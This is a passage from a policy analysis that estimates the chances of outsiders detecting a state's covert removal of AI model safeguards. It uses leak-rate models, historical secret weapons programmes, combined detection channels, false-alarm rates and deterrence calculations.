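If confidential computation worked reliably, it would considerably ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because the inspecting state could learn more while the host revealed less. At a declared laboratory, the two governments might be able to confirm that a particular model had safeguards without exposing anything else about it. They would still have to trust the testing computer, so both would probably want to help build it.

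These methods would not help inspectors at a site the state never declared. If an army kept an altered model on sixteen chips in an ordinary military building, the inspectors would have no log to read and no model to load into the testing computer. Managed access would protect the army's secrets during a visit, but the inspectors would first need a reason to visit that building.

In Daley's proposed agreement, the joint office asks for access only after evidence suggests a violation, so evidence about an undeclared site must first come from a source other than inspection. Scher and colleagues accept that states may not be able to gather intelligence on work inside a rival's military facilities. Their draft therefore also relies on whistleblowers and would offer them asylum.

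## Whether insiders talk, and how past secret programmes were found

Somebody who works in a particular military building might give inspectors a reason to visit it when they have no other. The chance of this depends on how many people know what goes on inside, how long they must keep quiet, and what they would gain or lose by talking.

### A formula for leaks

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) built a simple model based on how many people share a secret and how long they have to keep it. He used it to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, by estimating how long that many people could have kept the secret.

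The model assumes that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance of revealing it each year, on purpose or by accident. It also assumes that people act independently and that a single leak exposes everything. If N people keep a secret for t years, and each has a chance r of leaking it in any one year, the expected number of leaks is r × N × t. The chance of at least one leak is then about:

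1 − e^(−rNt)

Here e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718. The difficulty lies in estimating r. Grimes used three American secrets that eventually came out:

- PRISM was a programme through which the National Security Agency (NSA) collected internet users' data. Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed it in 2013.
- In the Tuskegee study, public health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Peter Buxtun exposed it in 1972.
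- The FBI's forensic laboratory produced unreliable evidence for criminal trials. Frederic Whitehurst, who worked there, exposed this in 1998.

| Secret | Most people who could have known | Years until exposure | Leaks per person per year (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10^-6 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10^-6 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10^-4 |

The figure for PRISM is easy to check. 30,000 people keeping a secret for six years makes 180,000 person-years. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, and a 50% chance requires about 0.693 expected leaks. Dividing 0.693 by 180,000 gives about 3.9 × 10^-6 leaks per person per year. Grimes's own, slightly more elaborate formula gives 4.09 × 10^-6.

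Grimes used this lowest rate, one leak for every 245,000 person-years, in the main calculations to give the imagined conspirators the best chance of keeping their secret. The table applies the simple formula to a secret that lasts five years, using the lowest and highest of the three rates.

| People who know | Chance of a leak at the lowest rate | Chance of a leak at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
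| 50 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 5,000 | 10% | More than 99% |
| 50,000 | 64% | Almost certain |

For 50,000 people, Grimes's own formula gives 60%, compared with 64% from the simple version. Grimes's formula unrealistically caps the chance of a leak within one year at 63%, however many people know. The simple version has no such cap, and the two give nearly the same results for small groups.

### Why the leak rate is uncertain

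Grimes's paper also modelled secrets whose keepers gradually die, but it made an error in these cases. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader's comment on the journal's website, pointed out that the calculated chance that a secret had been exposed fell over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the faulty equations. The error does not affect the five-year examples, because they assume a constant number of people.

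The lack of data is a more serious problem. Another reader, Martin Robbins, objected in the same discussion that nobody could derive a general leak rate from three examples when one had a rate more than 50 times as high as the others. The journal's editor for the paper replied that three estimates were better than none. Five years later, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applied the model to rumours about the pandemic, but reused the earlier rate without adding new cases.

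Grimes's estimate of the leak rate is also too high because it is based on three secrets that all came out. Nobody knows how many similar programmes remain secret, but if there were nine of the same size and age for every exposed programme like PRISM, the true rate would be about a tenth of the estimate. The chance of a leak within five years among 5,000 people would fall from 10% to 1%.

Grimes's staff numbers bias the estimate in the opposite direction. The 30,000 people in the PRISM calculation were the NSA's entire workforce, and most probably knew nothing about the programme. If only 3,000 knew, the leak rate would be ten times as high. Grimes chose large numbers deliberately and thinks the true rate is probably higher for most secrets. The two errors may partly cancel out, but there is no evidence that they cancel exactly.

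The model also assumes that any leak is enough to expose the secret. But an insider has to reach someone who will act, and usually needs proof. Between 1992 and 1997, Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors at the FBI, who ignored them. Snowden took documents that journalists could examine. A technician who only told a foreign journalist that an army laboratory had an unrestricted AI model would create suspicion, but the government could deny the story.

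People also differ in how much they have to lose. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility". A secret is highly defectible if an insider would lose little and gain a lot by revealing it, though the gain need not be money. Snowden faced a high risk of punishment, but he evidently valued the result more.

An unrestricted model may give insiders less reason to speak than the secrets Grimes studied. Buxtun and Whitehurst learned of practices that harmed identifiable people. An engineer who removes a model's refusals so that intelligence analysts can process secret documents may see the work as routine maintenance. The same engineer might react differently after learning that the government planned to use the model against its political opponents.

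### How many people would know about an AI project

Baker and colleagues' highest count of the people who build a leading model was the 1,254 contributors credited on Gemini. That list probably leaves out many others who might notice a violation, including those who build and maintain the data centres.

If a state trained a model in secret with a team as large as Gemini's, the chance of a leak within five years would be about 2.5% at Grimes's lowest leak rate and 78% at the highest. At the lowest rate, even a team that large would probably keep the secret.

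Suppose instead that 50 people, including engineers, commanders, security officers and the first users, knew that the state had removed the safeguards from a finished model. The chance of a leak within five years would be 0.1% to 6%. But the state might gain its advantage within a month, and the chance of a leak in that month would be about 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 1,000.

More people would encounter the model if the government used it widely. If 100,000 officials knew it was a secret violation, the chance of a leak within a year would be about 34%, even at the lowest rate. But most officials would not know that, and Grimes counts only people who know enough to give the secret away. An official whose software never refused a request might reasonably assume it was supposed to work that way. A government could also give each office a version with a narrow set of tasks, so that few people saw everything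 the model would do.

AI systems that write code and run experiments could reduce the number of insiders further. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) raise the same concern about nuclear weapons, arguing that AI may soon replace some of the skilled staff a state needs to design a bomb and conceal the work. For a small team, the chance of a leak is nearly proportional to the team's size. If AI did nine-tenths of the work of the 1,254 people credited on Gemini, the chance of a leak within five years, at the lowest leak rate, would drop from 2.5% to about 0.3%.

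Even if AI can do all the engineering, Baker and colleagues expect a project to keep some people, including its leaders, the staff who build and maintain data centres, and those who supervise the AI systems. Their involvement would preserve some chance of discovering a large training project. Automation matters less for the removal of safeguards, because so few people are involved already. Cutting the team from 50 people to 10 would reduce the chance of a leak from 0.1% to 0.02% at the lowest leak rate.

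### What whistleblower programmes could add

Treaty proposals include measures to make insiders more likely to talk. Scher and Thiergart suggest guaranteeing asylum to people who report violations and giving them contact channels that would withstand intense surveillance by their own government. They judge such a programme highly feasible and think states could set one up within a year.

Baker and colleagues also propose confidentially showing staff some of what their employer had told inspectors, to help them recognise a violation. An engineer could then notice if the declaration omitted a project. If everyone attended the regular meetings with inspectors, a whistleblower would also be harder to identify.

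These meetings need the state's cooperation, so they are useful mainly at declared laboratories. A state could keep the staff of a covert project off any list it gave to inspectors. Another country could still offer those staff rewards and asylum without the state's permission, but an army engineer would have to hear about the offer, trust it, and get out of the country, perhaps with a family.

No one has measured how much a whistleblower programme would raise the leak rate. If it raised Grimes's lowest rate tenfold, the chance of a leak within five years would rise from 10% to 64% for a secret that 5,000 people knew, but only from 0.1% to 1% for a secret that 50 people knew. For an even chance of a leak from the group of 50 within five years, the programme would have to raise the rate almost 700-fold, to about eleven times the rate Grimes found for the FBI. Whistleblower programmes are therefore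 much more promising against large projects than small ones.

### Interviews and lie detection

Interviews could reveal a violation even if nobody wanted to report it. Scher and Thiergart propose holding them in neutral places and guaranteeing interviewees' safety. They rate this, too, as highly feasible within a year.

A small team can rehearse a consistent story, and inspectors must also choose the right people to question. Suppose a country had 20,000 AI specialists, 50 of whom knew about an unrestricted model. If inspectors interviewed 200 specialists at random, they would have a 39% chance of questioning at least one of the 50. That person would then have to make a mistake or decide to tell the truth for the interview to reveal the model.

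Better lie detectors would help, but they would have to be extremely accurate. In 2003 the US National Research Council gave the hypothetical example of polygraph tests on 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. If the test were set to catch eight of the ten spies, about 1,600 innocent employees would also fail it. Inspectors using a test with similar error rates would wrongly flag about 200 people for every liar they caught, and the accused state could plausibly dismiss the results.

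Baker and colleagues say that more reliable lie detection would make interviews more robust, but they do not recommend developing it because governments could abuse it. A state could use it to find out which of its own employees were thinking of speaking to inspectors. Reliable lie detection might therefore increase detection in states that allowed inspections but reduce leaks from states that refused them.

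### Open and authoritarian states

The estimated leak rate may not apply to an authoritarian state, because all three secrets Grimes used were American. The United States has independent newspapers, opposition politicians and courts, so an insider has several places to take a story. California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI companies who report dangers. In 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* also covered the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a proposed federal law.

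Protection is much weaker for people who work on classified projects. American intelligence staff can report concerns to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but the law does not protect them if they give secrets to the press. The government charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since 2013.

An authoritarian government can impose harsher punishments, threaten relatives and stop newspapers from publishing what they learn. But its employees may have more reasons to resent it, and rival intelligence services try to recruit them.

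A Chinese project to build chipmaking machines shows that strict secrecy does not always work. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print tiny circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that a laboratory in Shenzhen had secretly built a working prototype.

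The project recruited former ASML engineers and gave them identity cards with false names. One recruit recognised several old colleagues, who were also using aliases. Teams at Huawei, which coordinated much of the wider effort, did not know what other teams were doing. Staff on semiconductor teams often slept at work, and those with more sensitive tasks had restricted access to phones. Despite these precautions, several people with knowledge of the project spoke to Reuters on condition of anonymity.

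Grimes's method allows a rough comparison between countries. The Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people and kept its main secret for about 16 years, which gives a leak rate of about 1.4 × 10^-6, roughly a third of the lowest American figure. If 5,000 people had known about the Chinese lithography project for six years, its rate would be about 2.3 × 10^-5, almost six times the lowest American figure. The Chinese estimate is especially uncertain because many of the engineers may have known only about their own part of the work.

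Both of these secrets came out, so the two cases share the weakness of Grimes's sample. They do not show that authoritarian states leak less, but an authoritarian state with a small, loyal team could have a much lower leak rate, and we would have no public case from which to calculate it.

### How past secret programmes came to light

Grimes's model covers only leaks by insiders, but spies, satellites, exiles and inspectors can also expose a secret. The table therefore compares eight real programmes and one false alarm from the historical record. "In time" means before the state had what it was trying to build, or before the programme was in full operation. Many of the figures are approximate, and three sites have no reliable public staff count.

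| Programme | Approximate staff | Years hidden | What revealed it | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 | Several thousand | About 10 | Inspections after the Gulf War, with help from a defector | Yes, but only because Iraq had lost a war |
| Iran's Natanz enrichment plant | Unknown | About 2 | An exile group's announcement in 2002 | Yes, before it enriched uranium |
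| Iran's Fordow enrichment plant | Unknown | About 3 | Western intelligence; Iran admitted it in 2009 | Yes, before it enriched uranium |
| Syria's reactor | Unknown | About 6 | Photographs obtained by Israeli intelligence in 2007 | Yes, before it operated |
| South Africa's nuclear bomb | 100–300 at the weapons plant | About 19 | The president's announcement in 1993 | No, it had built six bombs and dismantled them |
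| Soviet Biopreparat | 30,000 | About 16 | A scientist who defected in 1989 | No, it had already developed weapons |
| NSA's PRISM | Up to 30,000 | 5–6 | Snowden, a contractor | No, it had run for years |
| China's EUV prototype | Thousands in the wider effort | Up to 6 | People who spoke to Reuters in 2025 | Yes, before it made chips |
| Iraq in 2003 (false alarm) | No active programme | None | False testimony and misread purchases | Not applicable |

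Outsiders learned of five of the eight programmes in time, but each of those five needed large or unusual equipment that took years to build. Other governments had years to find Syria's reactor, for example, before it could produce any plutonium. A state that removes a model's safeguards may finish within an hour, which would give outsiders no comparable time to detect the work.

The lithography project also depended on foreigners in ways that an AI project might not. It hired engineers from a Dutch company and bought parts of old machines through intermediaries. Even so, outsiders learned of the prototype only after it was generating EUV light. This was still early in the project, as Reuters' sources thought 2030 was a realistic date for working chips. The prototype had not produced any chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

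Confirmation came ten months later, in October 2026, when Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, said openly that China was developing its own EUV technology, as WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported. Until then, the main public evidence for the prototype had been the word of unnamed people. A similar report about an unrestricted model might never be confirmed, because the state would have no product to advertise.

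Outsiders suspected some of the programmes before the dates in the table. A Soviet satellite spotted a nuclear test site in South Africa in 1977, sixteen years before the president's announcement. Western governments suspected a Soviet biological weapons programme after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, but the Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat. In both cases, outsiders learned the size of the programme only much later.

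### How nuclear inspectors performed

Nuclear inspectors have the longest record of looking for secret work. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews that record and finds that the strongest inspection systems had no known major failures, but weaker early versions missed several serious violations.

The IAEA began with agreements that let it check the nuclear material at sites a state had declared. It aims for at least a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material from those sites. As far as Baker could establish, no state has tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a site under these safeguards.

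Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria wanted a bomb and built secret sites while under basic safeguards agreements with the IAEA, and the agency failed to notice. It also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. All of these programmes ended, or came to light, before they produced a weapon.

The failure in Iraq led to a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Baker found no known case of a state under the protocol building a secret plant to make nuclear fuel or bomb material. But few states under the protocol have sought a bomb, so it is nearly untested. Its clearest success was in Iran, where inspectors took samples at three suspect sites and found particles of processed uranium.

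Nuclear inspectors still depend on national intelligence agencies for most of their tips about undeclared sites, and Baker considers this help irreplaceable. The IAEA has no reliable method of its own for searching a whole country. For 2021, it reported that it was still working to rule out undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol.

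This record is good evidence that inspections can push cheating away from declared sites, but weaker evidence that inspectors would find a hidden AI model. Making uranium or plutonium for a bomb requires large plants, and uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later. Removing a model's safeguards leaves no such trace in a building.

Assembling a nuclear weapon is a better comparison. Allison and Herzog explain that a state can do this in small laboratories or at scattered sites, where outsiders can hardly observe it. Inspectors have therefore concentrated on the earlier step of producing uranium and plutonium, which is easier to see. A state that starts from an open-weight model has no comparable earlier step.

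### The false alarm in Iraq

The failures before 1991 gave governments reason to think that Iraq might be hiding weapons again. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards with more than a thousand staff, found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

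An insider was partly responsible for the mistake. An Iraqi engineer seeking asylum in Germany, code-named Curveball, claimed to have worked on mobile laboratories for biological weapons. He admitted in 2011 that he had made this up. American analysts also thought that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges, but the tubes were for rockets.

Some treaty proposals would offer whistleblowers money or asylum. This could lead to another case like Curveball's, because the rewards would encourage people with invented stories as well as people with real information. Inspectors could check some claims by visiting the site. UN inspectors were doing this in Iraq in early 2003 and had reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but the invasion went ahead.

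A false accusation about an AI model would be even harder to disprove. Inspectors who found no centrifuges in a building could at least say that it was not an enrichment plant. But if inspectors found sixteen chips and a model with safeguards, the accuser could say that the state had moved the unrestricted copy elsewhere, and an innocent state could not prove that it had no such copy.

### Secrets that never came out

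The public eventually learned about all eight real programmes in the table. The table cannot include a programme that a state hid successfully and never disclosed, so the five out of eight discovered in time do not imply a detection rate of about 60%. If there were also eight similar programmes that nobody ever found, the rate would be about 30%.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes remain undiscovered. A bomb can deter enemies and bring prestige only if other countries know about it, so a state that builds one has a motive to reveal it. New leaders may also disclose their predecessors' programmes, as South Africa's president did.

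A state has less reason to reveal an unrestricted AI model than a nuclear weapon. The model can help with surveillance, hacking or planning while rivals know nothing about it, and announcing that it refuses no orders would bring little prestige. A new government might still disclose it, but the previous one could delete the files before leaving office. Undiscovered cases may therefore be much more common for AI models than for nuclear weapons.

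Most of the known programmes were also far larger than a team that removes safeguards. Biopreparat had 600 times as many people as the 50-person team in the earlier example, and even the Chinese lithography project had about 100 recent graduates taking machines apart to study the components.

South Africa's nuclear weapons programme is the closest match in size. According to the physicist David Albright, who studied the programme, the weapons plant employed about 100 people when it opened in the early 1980s, of whom about 20 built the bombs. By 1989 it employed 300. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, there would be only a 2% chance that any of 300 people would reveal a secret within 19 years. Foreign governments strongly suspected that South Africa had the bomb, but they had no confirmation until the president announced that the bombs no longer existed.

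## What the separate chances of detection add up to

Outsiders would have several ways of learning about an unrestricted model, as they did with South Africa's bombs. Each looks weak against a self-sufficient state, but together they can still add up to a good chance of detection, provided they do not all fail for the same reason.

### The formula for independent channels

A project stays secret only if every channel of detection fails. If the channels are independent, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely, the chance that they all fail is the product of their separate chances of failure. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

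1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)…

Here p1, p2 and so on are each channel's chance of success. For example, if two channels each have a 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%, because both would fail 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7).

The cases below use four channels of detection. Hardware means evidence from chips, buildings and electricity. Audits include checks by regulators, inspectors and suppliers. Insiders are staff who choose to speak. Foreign intelligence covers spying, intercepted messages and hacking. Detection means that another government becomes confident enough to act in private, even without proof to show the public.

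### Two illustrative states

The yearly chances in the first four rows are assumptions, chosen to show how the formula works.

| Channel | Dependent state | Self-sufficient state |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20% | 1% |
| Audits | 30% | 0% |
| Insiders | 20% | 1% |
| Foreign intelligence | 30% | 10% |
| **At least one within a year** | **69%** | **12%** |
| **At least one within five years** | **99.7%** | **47%** |

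The dependent state's yearly chance of detection is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7), or 69%. The self-sufficient state's is 1 − (0.99 × 1 × 0.99 × 0.9), or 12%, so it has an 88% chance of escaping detection in any one year. Its chance of escaping five years in a row is 0.88⁵, or about 53%, which leaves a 47% chance of detection over the five years.

Foreign intelligence alone would give a 41% chance of detection over five years, so the other three channels contribute only about six percentage points of that 47%. Similarly, Scher and colleagues expect the inspectorate in MIRI's draft treaty to rely primarily on member states for key intelligence.

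A dependent state has a 69% risk of detection only while it relies on outsiders for something it cannot make or download, such as the newest model or enough computing to serve a whole government. If it already owns sixteen suitable chips and downloads an open-weight model, it needs no supplier, and its risk falls towards the self-sufficient state's 12%.

### Which figures rest on evidence

Evidence from chip smuggling gives some support to the 20% yearly chance of detecting hardware in a dependent state. Epoch AI found diversions in public records that amount to about 45% of its median estimate of the computing capacity smuggled into China by the end of 2025. A 20% yearly chance adds up to 49% over three years, which is close to that share, so it is at least plausible. But the 45% is a share of chips, not of buyers, and comes mostly from two very large cases. A state that bought a few dozen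 chips might be much more likely to go unnoticed.

The 1% for a self-sufficient state reflects how hard small sites are to see. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts, but missed all four smaller ones. The sample is tiny, and a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. However, even the smallest of the four had a capacity of 500 kilowatts, about 24 times what sixteen H100s and their servers need. A data centre with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units.

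Ownership records cover more chips than satellite images do, but they don't show where the chips are. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It had traced just 15% of the total to specific buildings, partly because it looked only for large sites.

The leak model gives a rough check on the figures for insiders. If 50 people know the secret, Grimes's highest leak rate gives a 1.2% chance of a leak each year and the lowest gives 0.02%. The 1% assumed for the self-sufficient state is therefore near the top of the range. At the highest rate, the dependent state's 20% would require about 900 insiders, and at the lowest, about 55,000. The 20% may therefore be too high for a small project, although foreign employees have somewhere safer to take their story than the leakers in Grimes's examples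 did.

The 30% for audits is a guess, because no one has published a rate at which suppliers or inspectors discover that a government has removed a model's safeguards. The zero for the self-sufficient state is better founded, because its auditors report to its own government and would not tell other countries what they found.

Foreign intelligence matters most and has the weakest evidence. Agencies don't publish their success rates, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that public information gives little basis for estimating what agencies could find by combining all their methods. Changing this one assumption changes the self-sufficient state's result a great deal:

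| Yearly chance from foreign intelligence | Detection by any channel within a year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 18% |
| 10% | 12% | 47% |
| 20% | 22% | 70% |

As a crude historical comparison, the eight real programmes in the earlier table stayed hidden for a total of about 67 years before coming to light, or roughly one exposure for every eight years of secrecy. This happens to match the 12% yearly chance for the self-sufficient state. But the historical rate is probably too high for an unrestricted model, because the table omits undiscovered programmes, most of those it includes were far larger, and it counts South Africa's own announcement as an exposure.

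### When the channels fail together

One secrecy order can keep auditors out, frighten potential whistleblowers and leave fewer documents for a foreign spy to copy. In that case the channels are not independent, and the formula overstates the overall chance of detection.

The error could be large for the dependent state. If the four channels overlapped as much as possible, so that the weaker ones succeeded only when foreign intelligence or audits also did, the yearly chance of detection would fall from 69% to 30%. For the self-sufficient state, it would fall only from 12% to 10%, because one channel provides most of it.

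The self-sufficient state's five-year figure is much less reliable, because it is calculated as if the chance of detection were the same each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. A state that escapes notice in one year probably has a loyal team, a well-chosen site and rivals without a good source, and all three are likely to last into the next year.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the project is sealed, meaning that no channel can detect it in any year, and a 40% chance that the original odds apply. The chance of detection over five years is then 0.4 × 47%, or about 19%. It rises to 29% after ten years and can never exceed 40%.

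Sealing also lowers the chance of detection in the first year, from 12% to 5%, which accounts for some of the fall from 47% to 19%. If 12% were already the average for sealed and unsealed projects together, an unsealed project would have a 29% chance of discovery each year, and the average chance of detecting a project within five years would be 33%. So even if the yearly estimate is right, compounding it over five years can overstate the chance of detection by a third or more.

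Sealing also affects what other governments should conclude from finding nothing. At the start, they would put the chance that a project was sealed at 60%. If the project existed and they had not found it after five years, they should raise that estimate to 74%, and their chance of finding it in the sixth year would be 3%.

The 60% is another guess, and there are reasons to think it is too high for a large project. Baker and colleagues observe that a state hiding from one detection method can expose itself to another. One method can also make another more effective. For example, an intelligence agency can learn from an engineer's tip which building to watch, and the agency's findings can justify an inspection.

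Both effects would make detection more likely than the simple formula implies. They are much weaker for a sixteen-chip project, because it needs no special building and may never produce the first tip.

### How late the discovery would come

Wasil and colleagues want verification to give early and reliable warnings. A 47% chance of detection over five years is fairly unreliable, and five years is also very late to detect the removal of safeguards.

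The computing may take only minutes, but preparation and testing could stretch the whole job to a week. If the risk of detection is spread evenly over the year, the chance of discovery during that week is about 1 in 400 for the self-sufficient state and 1 in 50 for the dependent state. If neither project were sealed, outsiders would have an even chance of discovering the dependent state's model after about seven months and the self-sufficient state's after about five and a half years.

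| Time available to outsiders | Dependent state | Self-sufficient state |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 2% | 0.2% |
| Three months | 25% | 3% |
| One year | 69% | 12% |
| Five years | 99.7% | 47% |

If an oversight regime detected anything, it would almost always be possession or use of the model, long after the alteration itself. Late detection could still be valuable. A government that learned in the third year that its rival had an unrestricted model could strengthen its own defences or warn the people the model might be used against. But it would be too late to prevent the model from being made, and the government could not be sure of destroying every copy.

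The risk of a leak may also rise once the government puts the model into wide use. This would improve the odds of eventual detection but make it even more likely that detection came after the model was in use.

Inspectors can shorten some delays by collecting and checking declarations more often. Baker and colleagues estimate that this can make most methods several times faster, with costs rising by roughly the same multiple. It helps only with computers and models that the state has declared.

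A covert attempt to build superintelligence would give outsiders far more time to detect it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculated that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. At 12% a year, and assuming independence, outsiders would have a 71% chance of finding it within ten years. The same yearly odds could therefore give them a good chance of detecting a secret superintelligence project in time, but almost no chance of doing so for the removal of safeguards.

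### False alarms

The figures so far give the chance of detecting a state that has an unrestricted model. Governments also need to know how often an alarm would be right, which depends on how many states have such a model and how often the method flags states that don't.

Suppose that 5% of states have an unrestricted model, and that over five years a detection method flags 47% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 200 states, 10 would have a model, and the method would flag about 5 of those. It would also flag 19 of the other 190, so only about one in five of the 24 flagged states would have a model.

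Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.05 × 0.47) ÷ (0.05 × 0.47 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.20

If sealed projects reduce the method's success rate to 19%, only about one alarm in eleven is correct. At the original success rate, the method would have to flag no more than about 0.3% of innocent states in five years for nine alarms in ten to be correct.

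The 5% and the 10% are both assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the first. Governments would suspect some countries more than others. If they already thought there was a 50% chance that a particular state had an unrestricted model, perhaps because it had advertised for one, an alarm would raise their estimate to 82%.

The absence of an alarm would be much less informative, lowering the same government's estimate only from 50% to 37%. Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence in compliance as a level a verifier might accept. A government starting at 50% would reach that level only if the method found 90% of violators, with the same rate of false alarms.

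Adding channels can increase false alarms. If four independent channels each wrongly flagged 10% of innocent states and governments acted on any one flag, they would wrongly suspect 34% of them. With a 47% detection rate, only one alarm in fifteen would be right.

Governments could instead wait for a second method to confirm the first. If both methods had the original error rates and were independent, two alarms about the same state would be right 54% of the time. But only 22% of the states that had a model would trigger both alarms. The second alarm would also add much less evidence if it came from the same source as the first. For example, two agencies that both relied on Curveball's story about Iraqi weapons laboratories would not have confirmed it independently.

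A search for buildings would have the same problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide with more than 0.1 megawatts of power. If a search covered 20,000 of them and wrongly flagged 1%, it would produce 200 false leads. A site with sixteen chips would be too small to be included in the search.

An investigation can remove some false alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest taking more random samples at a suspicious site and assigning more analysts and satellites to it. They note that nuclear inspectors sometimes remeasure a plant's entire stock of material after an unclear finding, which is slow and expensive but can settle the question. An AI laboratory has no fixed stock of model copies, so a recount could not clear it of suspicion.

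### Published estimates of detection

Few people have published a probability that outsiders would find a covert AI project, and those who have made a judgement were thinking of much larger projects.

The clearest estimate comes from an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which one participant thought it more than 70% likely that espionage would uncover a covert project. The hypothetical project had about 100,000 hidden chips, more than 6,000 times as many as removing safeguards requires. The participants were also discussing a world in which the United States and China feared AI enough to dismantle much of their own chip industries, so their intelligence agencies would presumably be looking very hard.

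The participant gave no time frame for the 70%. Over ten years, it would imply a yearly chance of about 11%, close to the 10% assumed here for foreign intelligence. Over five years, it would imply about 21%. The 70% is an informal opinion and the 10% is a guess, so any agreement between them is not evidence for either.

The scenario also predicts, with fair confidence, that a project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents would eventually be discovered. But a commenter in another discussion, about the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, expected that if researchers found a way to run superintelligence on very little computing, both governments could run such systems without each other's knowledge. The two judgements are compatible because they concern projects of very different sizes.

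MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a training run spread over tens of thousands of small groups of chips. It concludes that a violator would be "highly unlikely" to keep the run secret, given chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections. One of its arguments is that technicians would have to visit every site. If 20,000 people understood what they were working on, the chance of a leak within a year would be 8% at Grimes's lowest leak rate and 99% at the highest. MIRI's confidence is reasonable if its other methods work or insiders talk fairly readily, but the number of people alone does not guarantee detection.

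Koopmanschap and Barten give no overall probability. They judge that outsiders could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. If a state did try, they think outsiders could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| Judgement | Size of project | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario's authors | About 500,000 H100-equivalents | Very likely, eventually |
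| Participant in the online discussion | About 100,000 chips | Above 70%, with no deadline |
| MIRI | Tens of thousands of small groups of chips | Secrecy "highly unlikely" |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | 10,000–100,000 H100-equivalents, hidden | Outsiders cannot rule it out |
| Scher | About 8 H100s | "Effectively undetectable" |

Scher's judgement was about research into better algorithms, but it is the only one in the table that concerns a project as small as removing safeguards. It suggests that the 1% assumed for hardware in the self-sufficient state may be too high. It does not cover spies or insiders, so the 10% for foreign intelligence remains a guess, with no published estimate for a project this small to check it against.

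## Whether a partial chance of detection deters

Even a 12% yearly chance of detection could deter a self-sufficient state if it had enough to lose.

### The break-even chance of detection

Let G be what a state gains if nobody detects its model, and L its overall loss if somebody does. If p is the chance of detection, the average value of cheating is:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

Obeying the rules has a value of zero by comparison. Cheating therefore does not pay when:

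p > G ÷ (G + L)

If a state would lose nine times what it hoped to gain if detected, any chance of detection above 10% should deter it (1 ÷ 10). If the loss is only half the gain, the chance must be above 67% (1 ÷ 1.5).

The same formula gives the loss needed to deter a state at a given chance of detection. The table applies it to the chances worked out for the two illustrative states.

| State and period | Chance of detection | Loss needed to deter |
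|---|---|---|
| Dependent, one year | 69% | 0.45 times the gain |
| Self-sufficient, one year | 12% | 7.3 times the gain |
| Self-sufficient, five years | 47% | 1.1 times the gain |
| Self-sufficient, five years, with a 60% chance that no channel works | 19% | 4.3 times the gain |

A moderate penalty could deter the dependent state, but it would take a very large one to deter the self-sufficient state. Deterrence looks easier over the longer periods, but a state also gains more from five years of use than from one.

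A state's loss from being caught is the penalty minus whatever it keeps from the violation. Suppose an unrestricted model is worth 10 units to a government, which gets 8 of them before anyone finds out, and the penalty is 5. The government is still 3 units ahead, so even certain detection would not deter it. Penalties must therefore be larger when other governments discover a violation late.

Detection also has to lead to a penalty. If governments punished only half the violations they found, the self-sufficient state's 12% chance of detection would become a 6% chance of punishment, and the loss would have to be nearly 16 times the gain to deter it.

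False accusations also weaken deterrence, because they make complying less safe. If governments punished 10% of innocent states, a loss nine times the gain from cheating would deter a state only if the chance of detection were above 19%, instead of 10%.

### The inspection game

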